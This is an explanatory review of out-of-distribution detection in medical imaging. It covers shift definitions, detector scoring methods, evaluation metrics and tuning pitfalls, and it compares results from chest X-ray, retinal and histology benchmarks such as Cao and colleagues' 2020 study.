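# Comparative benchmarks of out-of-distribution detectors on medical images

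## What these benchmarks test and how they score detectors

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data. In medical imaging, the model might sort chest X-rays by disease or outline tumours in brain scans, and its training images come from particular patients, machines and hospitals. New images from the same population, equipment and conditions are in-distribution (ID). Images that differ in content or in how they were acquired are OOD, although researchers disagree about which differences should count.

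Out-of-distribution detection is needed because an ordinary classifier has no way to reject an image. It divides a total probability of 1 among the classes it was trained on, so it assigns a diagnosis even to an image that belongs to none of them, often with high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and on average the network gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%. Similar errors occur in hospitals. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, mentions chest radiographs that enter a workflow for retinal photographs by mistake, where the diagnostic software may still report a probability of eye disease.

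A detector gives each image x a score s(x) and compares it with a threshold τ. If s(x) exceeds τ, the system treats the image as OOD and can withhold the diagnosis, attach a warning or send the case to a radiologist. Otherwise the image goes to the classifier as usual. Some detectors are separate programs that screen images before the diagnostic model runs. Others are post-hoc: they read the outputs or internal features of an existing model without retraining it. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of three medical benchmarks, focuses on post-hoc detectors because they are easy to add.

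Uncertainty estimation and anomaly detection use many of the same methods as OOD detection but have different aims. A classifier can be uncertain about an ordinary X-ray because two diseases look alike on it. Anomaly detection in medicine usually means finding disease by how it differs from healthy images, whereas OOD detection looks for unsuitable inputs. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, exclude this kind of disease detection from their survey but note that some authors also call it OOD detection.

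Researchers who propose a new detector usually choose the images it is tested on. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 100 conference papers for *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 methods on everyday photographs, and found no consistent pattern in the choice of test sets. This choice matters because the ranking of detectors can change with the data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, a nearest-neighbour detector scored 90.6 on the harder OOD images and the simplest baseline scored 88.0, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On ImageNet, with a thousand classes and a larger network, the nearest-neighbour detector scored 71.1 and the baseline 76.0. A paper that reported only one of these tests, however carefully run, would have given readers the wrong idea about the other. A benchmark therefore needs to run many detectors on the same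 images, and to do so on several sets of images.

### Kinds of shift

Hong and colleagues use the example of a classifier that tells lung opacity (a hazy patch in the lung) from pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on chest X-rays of normal contrast. *Covariate shift* changes the image's appearance but not its label, as in a poor-contrast X-ray of a patient with lung opacity. *Semantic shift* introduces something the labels do not cover, such as an X-ray of a collapsed lung.

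"Near" and "far" describe how much an image differs from the training data, whatever the cause. An X-ray of tuberculosis from the same hospital and machine would be near-OOD for this classifier, since it closely resembles the training images. A retinal photograph uploaded to the chest X-ray system by mistake would be far-OOD.

Zhang and colleagues also define OOD formally: a distribution is OOD when practically all of its probability mass lies in a region to which the training distribution gives practically none. Benchmark builders do not measure this strict condition in practice. They classify whole datasets as in-distribution or OOD by their labels and origin. The split between near and far OOD can also be a matter of convenience. Because ImageNet's thousand classes leave few subjects that are clearly remote, Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD datasets by how badly existing detectors did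 on them, so "near" there means little more than hard for the detectors of 2023.

The larger disagreement concerns covariate shift. OpenOOD counts an image as ID if its label belongs to the known classes, however odd the image looks, because a good classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. Hong and colleagues object that this puts two very different kinds of medical image into one category. A poor-contrast X-ray retains most of what the classifier relies on, so the classifier may well label it correctly. A CT slice of the same patient, with the same lung opacity, comes from a different imaging technique, and the classifier's output on it is meaningless. Hong and colleagues therefore add *contextual shift*, a change of imaging technique or body part, which a system should always reject.

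| Image sent to the chest X-ray classifier | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poor-contrast X-ray, lung opacity | Covariate-shifted ID: accept | Covariate shift: flag |
| CT slice, lung opacity | Covariate-shifted ID on a strict reading: accept | Contextual shift: flag |
| X-ray of a disease outside the labels | Near-OOD: flag | Semantic shift: flag |
| Retinal photograph | Far-OOD: flag | Contextual shift: flag |

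Gutbrod and colleagues keep the OpenOOD categories but move a contextual change into near-OOD once it is large enough to make the classifier unreliable.

These choices decide what counts as a mistake. Flagging a poor-contrast X-ray is correct in the right-hand column and a false alarm in the middle one. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) complained in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the literature had no consensus, with some papers dropping covariate-shifted images from their tests and others treating them as OOD. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes another convention, failure detection, which counts a covariate-shifted image as ID only if the classifier gets it right. This is probably closest to what a hospital wants, but the same blurred X-ray becomes ID for a robust classifier and OOD for a brittle one, so two teams with different classifiers no longer have the same test. Benchmarks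 still differ on this question. *CURE-OOD* (2026), which tests models that predict patients' survival, builds its ID and OOD groups from CT acquisition settings such as exposure time and X-ray tube current, differences that OpenOOD would count as ID.

### How detectors compute a score

Confidence-based detectors use what comes out of the classifier. The last layer of the network produces one number per class, the logit fᵢ, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

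pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the pᵢ, as a baseline. A low MSP suggests an OOD image, so in the notation above s(x) = −maxᵢ pᵢ. A detector needs only a difference in MSP between in-distribution and OOD images, so the MSP can be usable for sorting them even though it is a poor measure of confidence by itself. In their noise experiment, the network gave noise an MSP of 91%, but a randomly chosen real digit still had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time.

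ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced a year later, tries to widen that difference in two ways. It divides all the logits by a temperature T before the softmax, often a large one such as 1,000:

Sᵢ(x; T) = exp(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T)

Then it works out, for each pixel, which direction of change would raise the top class's softmax score, and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction:

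x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log maxᵢ Sᵢ(x; T))

The altered image x̃ goes through the network again, and its maximum softmax score is the ODIN score (low means OOD, as before). The pixel changes tend to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images, which separates the two groups. Medical classifiers often have only two classes, in which case the maximum softmax score depends only on the gap between the logits. Dividing by T shrinks every gap by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the images rank, and any gain has to come from the pixel changes.

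The energy score keeps a piece of information that softmax drops. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) derives it from the denominator of the softmax:

E(x) = −T · log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T)

The energy detector treats higher energy as a sign that an image is OOD. Suppose a two-class network gives one image the logits (5, 1) and another the logits (10, 6). Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 4 in both cases, so MSP gives both images the same score, 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982. With T = 1 the energies are −5.02 and −10.02, so the energy detector rates the image with the smaller logits as more likely to be OOD. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors on plant diseases, likewise notes that softmax normalises away the absolute size of the logits, while energy retains it. This helps only if training images get larger logits than OOD images, which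 the formula does not guarantee.

Feature-based detectors look further inside the network. Before the logits, the network represents each image as a long list of numbers, a feature vector z, and images that it treats as similar lie close together. The Mahalanobis detector, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), computes the mean μᵢ of the training features in each class and one covariance matrix C for all classes together. The score is the squared distance to the closest class, in units that take account of how much the features vary in each direction:

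s(x) = minᵢ (z − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μᵢ)

Suppose two features have variances of 9 and 0.25, and two points each lie 3 units from the mean, one along each feature's axis. The Mahalanobis distance (the square root of the expression above) is √(9/9) = 1 for the point on the wide axis and √(9/0.25) = 6 for the point on the narrow one. The second point is more suspect because training images often lie 3 units from the mean along the wide axis but almost never do along the narrow one. The full method repeats the calculation at several layers of the network, adds a small ODIN-like perturbation to the pixels and combines the layers' scores in a weighted sum.

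The calculation treats each class as one bell-shaped cloud, and a class that forms two separate clumps will have its mean in the empty space between them. A k-nearest-neighbours (KNN) detector makes no such assumption. It stores the feature vectors of the training images, finds the k-th closest one to the new image, z₍ₖ₎, and uses the distance:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Both methods miss differences that the network's features don't capture. A network trained to tell opacity from effusion may not represent a pacemaker, for example, and if two images get the same features, no distance between those features will separate them.

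Reconstruction-based detectors dispense with the classifier. An autoencoder, for example, squeezes an image into a short code and rebuilds it from the code, and its training set contains only normal images. The score is the average error over the n pixels of the rebuilt image x̂:

s(x) = (1/n) Σₖ (xₖ − x̂ₖ)²

This approach assumes that the network will rebuild unfamiliar content badly. However, the network may rebuild a lesion fairly well or blur fine but healthy texture. The approach is useful for scans because the error at each pixel provides a map of where the anomaly might be. Hong and colleagues list autoencoders, their probabilistic variants and diffusion models (which learn to recover images from noise) among these stand-alone detectors. A network trained to find artificial defects pasted or blended into normal images can also produce such a map.

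### Metrics and prevalence

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD images that a detector catches against the share of ID images that it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold. The area is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1, though many papers multiply these values by 100. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that either class can be called positive, because swapping the classes and negating the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged.

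The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR at 95% TPR) depends heavily on which class is called positive. This metric sets the threshold so that the detector classifies 95% of the positive class correctly, and reports the share of the other class that it misclassifies. Liang and colleagues call ID images positive, so their figure is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. Zhang and colleagues call OOD images positive. Read literally, their figure is the share of ID images that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD images. Gutbrod and colleagues say that they also treat OOD as positive, yet they set the threshold where the detector classifies 95% of the ID data correctly.

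Suppose that ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is then 0.91. A threshold of 1.64 accepts 95% of ID images, but also accepts 25% of OOD images. A threshold of −0.29 flags 95% of OOD images, but also flags 61% of ID images. The "FPR at 95% TPR" is therefore 25% if ID is the positive class and 61% if OOD is, so a reader who compares the figure across papers without checking the definition may be comparing two different quantities.

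Neither AUROC nor this false-positive rate depends on how common OOD images are. That makes them convenient for comparing detectors but rather misleading about daily use, where radiologists notice precision, the share of alarms that are correct. For example, a detector might catch 80% of OOD scans and raise a false alarm on 10% of ID scans. In a test set of 1,000 scans, half of them OOD, it makes 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so its precision is 400/450 = 0.89. In a clinic where 2% of 1,000 scans are OOD, the same detector makes 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Its precision falls to 16/114 = 0.14, meaning about six in seven alarms are false.

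Average precision (AP) summarises the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the share of OOD images caught as the threshold moves. Many papers report AUPR, the area under that curve, which is almost the same. The chance level for both equals the share of OOD images in the test set, so an AP means little without knowing that share. In two of Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, MSP had similar AUROCs but very different AUPRs. With photographs of scenes as the OOD class for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC was 95 and the AUPR was 97, where chance was 67. With news stories on unfamiliar subjects, the AUROC was 92 but the AUPR was only 56, because OOD stories made up 4.5% of the test, which put chance at 4.5.

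The problem grows when a benchmark scores every pixel, or every voxel (the 3D equivalent), as well as the whole scan. If a lesion fills 500 of a scan's 10 million voxels, the chance-level AP is 0.00005. Pixel-level APs can look very poor beside sample-level ones for this reason alone.

### Tuning on OOD examples

Most detectors have settings to choose: T and ε for ODIN, k for nearest neighbours, the weight of each layer for the Mahalanobis method. The obvious way to choose them is to try several values on some ID and OOD images and keep the best. Liang and colleagues tried ten values of T and 21 of ε on 1,000 images held out from each OOD test set. With the chosen values, ODIN misclassified 4.3% of OOD images as ID on one pair of datasets, compared with 34.7% for the MSP baseline. But as *Generalized ODIN* (2020) notes, this procedure yields a separate ε for every OOD dataset in the benchmark.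 A hospital cannot tune a detector this way because it does not know which kind of OOD image it will receive next.

Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant, but later results give some reason to doubt this. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues allowed tuning only on OOD images whose categories did not occur in the test. In these tests, ODIN did worse than plain MSP on near-OOD images in all four standard benchmarks (82.9 against 88.0 AUROC on CIFAR-10, for instance), but better on far-OOD images in three of the four. ODIN thus lost the large and consistent lead it had in the original results. The change in tuning cannot be the only cause, since Zhang and colleagues also used other networks and removed some of the older test sets, in which traces of image resizing had made detection trivial.

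The Mahalanobis method also depends on OOD examples when it uses several layers, because a logistic regression sets the layer weights from both ID and OOD data. How much this helps depends on where the OOD examples come from. Gutbrod and colleagues use separate images for validation and testing but take both from the same near-OOD datasets. Detectors with tunable parameters can therefore adapt to the same kinds of shift they are later tested on, while MSP doesn't benefit because it has no parameters to tune.

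In the extreme case, the detector is trained on OOD images and becomes an ordinary classifier with "OOD" as one of its classes. The VUNO paper did this for retinal photographs. Its pool for training and internal testing held 9,108 standard retinal photographs and 36,801 other images, including chest X-rays, brain MRI scans, skin photographs and endoscopy pictures. A small ensemble of decision trees reached an AUROC of 1.000 using 39 hand-made measurements, such as how round the bright area is and whether the corners are dark. A deep network reached the same score. The result held on external images too, but two of the four external collections (the skin photographs and one set of endoscopy pictures) are also listed as sources for the internal pool, although the paper states that the external data served only for testing. A filter like this may be enough for a clinic that can list in advance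 the kinds of images likely to be submitted by mistake. The perfect score does not measure performance on retinal photographs showing diseases absent from the diagnostic model's training data, which would pass the filter because they also have a round bright area and dark corners.

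## Unrelated images, badly prepared images and unseen diseases: the 2020 benchmark by Cao and colleagues

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, compared OOD detectors on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. They knew of no earlier systematic comparison on medical images, so anyone building a diagnostic system had little basis for choosing a detector. The detectors they tested all date from before 2020, and later studies have tested many newer ones. The benchmark is still useful because it separates three reasons an image might be unsuitable, and the detectors' performance varied greatly across the three.

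Cao and colleagues derived these three "use cases" from the mistakes and biases that can arise in collecting images. In use case 1, the image is unrelated to the task, such as a picture of a cat or, less obviously, a wrist X-ray submitted to a chest X-ray system. Use case 2 covers incorrectly taken or processed images of the right body part. They may be blurred, underexposed or badly cropped, or they may show the chest from the side when the classifier learned from frontal views. Use case 3 covers properly taken images of a kind that the training data happens to lack, such as those of patients with an implant or with a disease that the training labels don't include.

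Gutbrod and colleagues later matched use case 1 to far-OOD, use case 2 to covariate shift and use case 3 to near-OOD. The match between use case 2 and covariate shift is loose, because a classifier for frontal chest X-rays can't be expected to read a side view reliably, even though it shows the same patient with the same disease. Cao and colleagues treat all three use cases as OOD, so flagging a blurred X-ray counts as correct in their benchmark.

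### The images

The benchmark has four ID sets, each with its own classifier, because a diagnostic program usually handles one type of image. All four use the same nine collections of unrelated images, including handwritten digits, printed letters, pictures of clothes, everyday photographs and white noise.

| ID images and the classifier's task | Use case 1: unrelated | Use case 2: incorrectly prepared | Use case 3: unseen condition |
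|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal chest X-rays (NIH): ten findings | Common set; X-rays of bones and joints (MURA) | PadChest X-rays: side view, front-to-back, horizontal front-to-back, children | NIH X-rays with four other findings |
| Side-view chest X-rays (PadChest): the same ten findings | Common set; MURA | PadChest X-rays: back-to-front, front-to-back, horizontal front-to-back, children | PadChest X-rays with the same four other findings |
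| Retinal photographs (DRD): diabetic retinopathy or none | Common set | Poor-quality and outlier photographs (DRIMDB) | Photographs from a glaucoma dataset (RIGA) |
| Lymph node histology (PCAM): cancer or none | Common set; blood smears from a malaria dataset | Intestine and kidney tissue in various stains (ANHIR); breast tissue (IDC) | No test |

"Front-to-back" and "back-to-front" describe the path of the X-ray beam through the patient. The four findings left out of training were an enlarged heart, a nodule (a small round spot in the lung), a mass (a larger spot) and a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The benchmark contains 11 tests rather than 12 because Cao and colleagues could not find suitable data for a test of unseen conditions in histology.

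Some of these pairings change more than the use case calls for. The frontal ID X-rays come from the NIH collection and the incorrectly prepared ones from PadChest, so a detector could separate them by traces of where they were taken instead of by view. The side-view test avoids this problem because both groups come from PadChest. The retinal photographs with and without glaucoma also come from different collections, and a detector that flags the RIGA images may be responding to the camera. In histology, the use case 2 images show other organs instead of badly prepared lymph node slides, and Gutbrod and colleagues would probably class them as near-OOD or far-OOD.

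Cao and colleagues also describe the frontal NIH X-rays inconsistently, as back-to-front in their list of datasets but front-to-back in their results. This matters because front-to-back X-rays are one of the groups the detectors were supposed to flag.

### Calibration and the choice of detectors

In each experiment, the researchers first trained the disease classifier and any other network the detector needed on ID images. They then calibrated the detector on images labelled as ID or OOD. Finally, they ran it on new ID images and on OOD images from datasets not used for calibration.

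An earlier study of everyday photographs, digits and letters, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, gives the clearest reason for keeping the OOD datasets apart. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) trained a network to tell an ID dataset from one OOD dataset. It was almost perfect on new images from the same two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the OOD images came from a third dataset, because it had learned to recognise one particular kind of outlier. They therefore proposed using separate datasets for ID, calibration and the final measurement, and averaged each detector's accuracy over 308 such combinations.

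Cao and colleagues took a similar approach but allowed more variety in the calibration images. For frontal chest X-rays and use case 1, they had 14 groups of OOD images: the nine collections in the common set and five body regions from MURA. They drew three groups at random for calibration and tested on the other 11. In use cases 2 and 3, they calibrated on one group and tested on the rest, so they might calibrate a detector on X-rays of enlarged hearts and then test it on nodules, masses and collapsed lungs. They ran each evaluation ten times, drawing new images each time.

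This separation was not possible for the retinal tests in use cases 2 and 3, which have only one OOD dataset each. Since the researchers split every OOD dataset into two halves, they presumably calibrated on one half and tested on the other. If so, these results are closer to the easy two-dataset test that Shafaei and colleagues warned about, and deserve less trust than the chest X-ray results.

The detectors fall into three classes according to what they need besides calibration images:

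- *Data-only* detectors need no trained network. The benchmark has a nearest-neighbour detector that compares a new image, pixel by pixel, with 1,000 stored training images.
- *Classifier-only* detectors use the disease classifier, a 121-layer network called DenseNet-121. They include MSP, ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and a nearest-neighbour detector on the network's features. Another detector, Score SVM, draws a boundary between ID and OOD images in the space of the logits.
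- *Auxiliary-model* detectors need a second network trained on ID images. These are mostly reconstruction-based autoencoders in several versions. One detector instead looks for nearest neighbours among the autoencoder's short codes.

The classifier-only group also includes the detector that came out on top, which Cao and colleagues call simply the *binary classifier*. It takes the feature vector z from the layer before the logits and applies logistic regression:

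P(OOD | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵀz + b)))

The calibration images determine the weights w and the constant b. This is a post-hoc detector, although one that needs OOD examples.

Cao and colleagues measured accuracy and AUPR, which they write as AUPRC. They used equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so chance is 50% for both measures. The two can disagree because only accuracy depends on the threshold. For example, an autoencoder might have reconstruction errors near 0.02 on ID X-rays, 0.30 on white noise and 0.05 on side views. Calibration on noise might put the threshold at 0.16, halfway between the errors on ID X-rays and noise. The detector would then accept every side view, so a hospital using it would get 50% accuracy on an equal mix of ID X-rays and side views. Its AUPRC would still be perfect because every side view has a higher error than every ID image.

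### Results by use case

Many of the detectors handled use cases 1 and 2 adequately on both sets of chest X-rays and on retinal photographs. Cao and colleagues did not say the same of histology. They concluded that fairly simple models are enough for unrelated and badly prepared images. The nearest-neighbour results support this, since comparing images with stored ones gave one of the best compromises between speed and accuracy. However, part of the success in use case 2 on the frontal X-rays could come from the change of collection.

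For unseen diseases, however, no detector was significantly more accurate than chance across the repeated trials, on either frontal or side-view chest X-rays. These are the cleanest tests in the benchmark, because the ID and OOD images come from the same collection and the intended difference is the disease. Without a change of hospital, view or body part, the detectors could find almost no difference between the two sets of images.

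To see why, Cao and colleagues drew maps of the autoencoder's codes, in which images with similar codes lie close together. The ID images formed groups that were easy to separate from the OOD images of use cases 1 and 2, but images of unseen diseases were thoroughly mixed in with the ID images. The maps probably make unseen diseases look harder to detect than they are, because the researchers shrank every image to 64 × 64 pixels before it entered an autoencoder. If a chest X-ray covers 35 cm, each pixel then spans more than 5 mm, and a nodule 1 cm across is about two pixels wide, which an autoencoder could easily miss. Poor resolution can't account for the whole failure, though, because only the autoencoders were limited to such small images, and an enlarged heart should remain visible even at that size.

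The calibration procedure may also have contributed. A binary classifier trained to flag enlarged hearts won't necessarily flag a collapsed lung, which changes a different part of the image. A threshold chosen on one disease has the same problem, to a lesser degree, when it is applied to three others. This makes the test harder, but a hospital would face the same difficulty.

### Overall ranking and computing costs

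Averaged over all the tests, the binary classifier had the highest accuracy and AUPRC, with the Mahalanobis detector close behind. Both were more accurate on average than every detector with an auxiliary model. The best three classifier-only detectors also beat all the auxiliary models on each type of image except retinal photographs. A hospital that already has a classifier would therefore gain little from a second network, though Cao and colleagues note that a second network may be the easier option when the main task is not classification. A more elaborate autoencoder with adversarial training was not noticeably better than the ordinary ones on frontal X-rays, so they left it out of the other three evaluations.

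Of the 11 tests in the average, four concern unrelated images, four incorrectly prepared images and three unseen conditions. In two of the three tests on unseen conditions, all the detectors performed near chance, so these tests could hardly affect the ranking. The ranking therefore mainly reflects performance in use cases 1 and 2, and is almost no help in choosing a detector for unseen diseases.

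Cao and colleagues also timed the detectors. Set-up time included searching for good settings and training any auxiliary network, and running time was the time per image. All the detectors seemed fast enough for online use. The Mahalanobis detector, even in a simpler version that uses a single layer, took considerably longer to set up and run than the other classifier-only detectors. This gives the binary classifier a practical advantage over its closest rival. A nearest-neighbour detector, KNN-8, had the best balance of time and accuracy, but it has to store training images. That may rule it out on a device with little memory, or where privacy rules prevent a hospital from sharing its patients' images with the software's users.

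### How far the binary classifier depends on OOD examples

Cao and colleagues recommend the binary classifier as the default OOD detector for medical images because it was the most accurate and is easy to build. Training it requires OOD images, preferably of several kinds.

All the detectors in the benchmark used OOD images for calibration, but some depended on these images more than others. MSP needs them only to set one threshold. DenseNet-121 produces 1,024 features, so the binary classifier has 1,025 parameters, all of which it must learn using OOD examples. If the only OOD dataset is, for example, handwritten digits, the classifier may rely on features that distinguish digits from X-rays but are useless for anything else.

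Cao and colleagues suspected that the binary classifier did so well because they had calibrated it on three OOD datasets. When they calibrated the four best detectors on fewer datasets, they found that the gap between the four closed quickly as the number of datasets rose. This suggests that the choice of detector matters most to a developer with only one or two kinds of OOD image. With several kinds, any of the four should give similar results, and simplicity becomes a better reason than accuracy to choose the binary classifier.

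The check covered only frontal chest X-rays and unrelated images, such as photographs, digits and X-rays of other body parts, which are easy to download. In use cases 2 and 3 the detectors had one OOD dataset at a time for calibration, so having three datasets cannot explain any success there. Cao and colleagues did not include the case of a developer with no OOD examples. The binary classifier would be unusable in that case, but MSP or a single-layer Mahalanobis detector could still run with a threshold that accepts, for example, 95% of ID images.

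### A different ranking from natural images

The detectors that did best in the medical benchmark were almost the opposite of those that Shafaei and colleagues had found to be best on natural images. ODIN came first in that earlier study, although its average accuracy was below 80%. Cao and colleagues used the same code for the detectors that appear in both studies and searched extensively for good settings, so they concluded that the difference must come from the data and the tasks.

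The overlap in the OOD images gives this explanation some support. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little list nine datasets, two of them random noise, in *OD test*, the code repository for their paper. These are probably the same nine as in the medical benchmark's common set. If so, much of the OOD material for use case 1 was the same in both studies, while the ID images changed from small photographs, digits and letters to X-rays and images of retinas and tissue.

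But the detectors also differed between the two benchmarks. Shafaei and colleagues' binary classifier was an entire network trained to separate an ID dataset from one OOD dataset. The medical version trains only a single layer, on features that a disease classifier has already learned, and uses up to three OOD datasets. It is much less able to overfit to its calibration images, so it may have done better for reasons unrelated to medicine. Shafaei and colleagues did not test the Mahalanobis detector, which ranked second on medical images, so its rank can't have reversed.

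The number of classes may also have hurt the performance of ODIN and MSP. The classifiers for retinal photographs and histology have only two classes, so ODIN's temperature does not help there, whereas most of the natural-image classifiers had ten or more. These factors make the reversal weaker evidence than it first appears, although Gutbrod and colleagues later tested many more detectors and similarly reported that rankings from natural images did not carry over to medical ones.

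### Criticism of the datasets

Gutbrod and colleagues consider the benchmark limited. They count eight post-hoc detectors, which they call basic, and eight that need additional training. They also argue that natural images have little relevance in a medical setting. Cao and colleagues had defended unrelated images on grounds of usability, because people make mistakes and a good program should reject the wrong file instead of diagnosing it. But a hospital is much more likely to receive a misfiled knee X-ray than a handwritten digit, and nine of the 14 groups of unrelated images for frontal chest X-rays come from outside medicine.

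Gutbrod and colleagues also object that most of the tests rely on a single OOD dataset or have no near-OOD data. This is clearly true of retinal photographs in use cases 2 and 3, and of histology, which has no images of unseen conditions. For chest X-rays, it depends on what counts as a dataset. The benchmark treats four views from PadChest as four datasets, but they share one source, and the four unseen findings also share one source. Using one source is a weakness if the aim is to sample many hospitals. For unseen diseases, however, it also prevents a detector from succeeding by picking up differences between hospitals, so the criticism does not undermine the finding that every detector failed there.

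## Chest X-ray comparisons since 2020

In 2020, Cao and colleagues found that no detector they tested beat chance on chest X-rays of unseen diseases. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021) reported in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that ODIN did far better than chance on a similar task, while the Mahalanobis detector, the best on natural images, did poorly. Later studies on chest X-rays examined why the Mahalanobis detector failed and tried other OOD images, such as pacemakers, side views and X-rays of children. The ranking of the detectors changed again on several of these kinds of images.

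### Unseen diseases within one collection

Berger and colleagues took all their X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection in which one image can have several labels. They kept only images whose labels did not mix ID and OOD findings. In the first test, they trained the classifier to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, and the OOD images showed fractures (4,300 ID and 7,200 OOD test images). In the second, they trained it to distinguish lung opacity from pleural effusion, and the OOD images showed fractures or pneumonia (6,000 ID and 8,100 OOD test images). For comparison, they ran the same detectors on a standard natural-image task, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and photographs of house numbers as the OOD set.

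Besides MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, they tested deep ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks and use the largest average as the score. They also averaged Mahalanobis distances over an ensemble. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | Enlarged heart or collapsed lung / fracture | Opacity or effusion / fracture or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
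| MSP | 0.939 | 0.678 | 0.458 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.960 | 0.704 | 0.445 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.984 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| Mahalanobis ensemble | 0.987 | 0.596 | 0.537 |
| ODIN | 0.964 | 0.841 | 0.862 |

Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off, reached 0.696 and 0.519 on the two X-ray tests.

In the second test, MSP and the deep ensemble had AUROCs below 0.5, so the classifiers tended to be more confident about the unseen diseases than about the ones they had learned. Pneumonia may partly explain this, because it usually appears on an X-ray as an opacity, and "lung opacity" was one of the two classes. A classifier that confidently labels pneumonia an opacity is mostly right. Berger and colleagues reported a single AUROC for fractures and pneumonia together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

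They then tested the two parts of ODIN separately. Temperature scaling alone gave an AUROC of 0.678 in the first test, the same as MSP, as the formula predicts for a two-class network. Changing the pixels alone gave 0.841, the same as the complete method. Temperature scaling still mattered for choosing a threshold, because without it the altered images all received probabilities near 1, which squeezed ID and OOD scores into a narrow range. A temperature of 1,000 made the network underconfident, and a temperature of 5 restored good calibration. The AUROC was the same in all three cases.

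Berger and colleagues first suspected that the Mahalanobis detector had failed because the layer it used had too many activations. That layer has 401,408 in the X-ray network and 40,960 in the natural-image network. They pooled neighbouring activations until only 25,088 remained, but the AUROC dropped from 0.60 to 0.56 or less, so size was probably not the main cause. In a two-dimensional map of the features, the two ID diseases overlapped and the fractures lay largely on top of them. The classes did not form the compact clouds that the Mahalanobis detector assumes, which offered a better explanation for its failure. The maps also showed that ODIN's pixel changes pulled the ID diseases further apart, although some fractures still overlapped with collapsed lungs.

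ODIN's success is hard to reconcile with its failure on unseen diseases in the benchmark by Cao and colleagues. The two studies used different image collections and different classifiers, with two classes in this study and ten findings in Cao's. Patients with fractures may also have been X-rayed in different circumstances, for example lying down after an accident. If so, ODIN could have responded to the circumstances as much as to the fracture. Using a single collection removes differences between hospitals but not between patients within a hospital.

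### The effect of layer choice on the Mahalanobis detector

Berger and colleagues measured the Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer, as many researchers do. One of them, Konstantinos Kamnitsas, later checked whether this was a good choice. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, measured the distance throughout an 18-layer network, ResNet18, in the following way:

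1. They passed the training images through the network and stopped after one operation, or module, such as a convolution or a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero). The output at that point is a stack of M feature maps, each a grid of D × D values.
2. They averaged each map to a single number, zₘ = (1/D²) Σ hₘ, where the sum runs over the grid. This turned each image into a vector of M numbers.
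3. They used these vectors to compute the Mahalanobis score of each test image, with a separate covariance matrix for each class.
4. They repeated the procedure after every other module, which gave an AUROC for each depth of the network.

The first OOD images were ordinary CheXpert X-rays with a grey square pasted at a random position, covering 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the image. Larger squares were easier to detect. Earlier layers detected the squares better than later ones, and the last hidden layer did poorly. A white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth. When Anthony and Kamnitsas optimised a weighted sum of the layers for one shape, detection of the other got worse. A likely reason is that early layers respond to local edges and contrast, while later layers mainly keep information that helps distinguish the diseases.

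To test detectors on real OOD images, they labelled half of CheXpert's frontal X-rays by hand, because the dataset's "support devices" label does not distinguish pacemakers from tubes and other equipment. They trained a classifier to recognise pleural effusion in patients without devices, then used X-rays with pacemakers as the OOD set. In a second experiment, they trained only on X-rays of men and used X-rays of women as the OOD set. They repeated both experiments with another network, VGG16.

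| Detector (AUROC) | Pacemaker, ResNet18 | Pacemaker, VGG16 | Women, ResNet18 | Women, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.570 | 0.566 |
| ODIN | 0.661 | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.644 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.552 |
| Mahalanobis, sum of all layers | 0.645 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.630 |
| Mahalanobis, sum without last hidden layer | 0.714 | 0.674 | 0.703 | 0.667 |
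| Mahalanobis, best single module | 0.751 (module 51) | 0.764 (module 40) | 0.722 (module 44) | 0.763 (module 43) |

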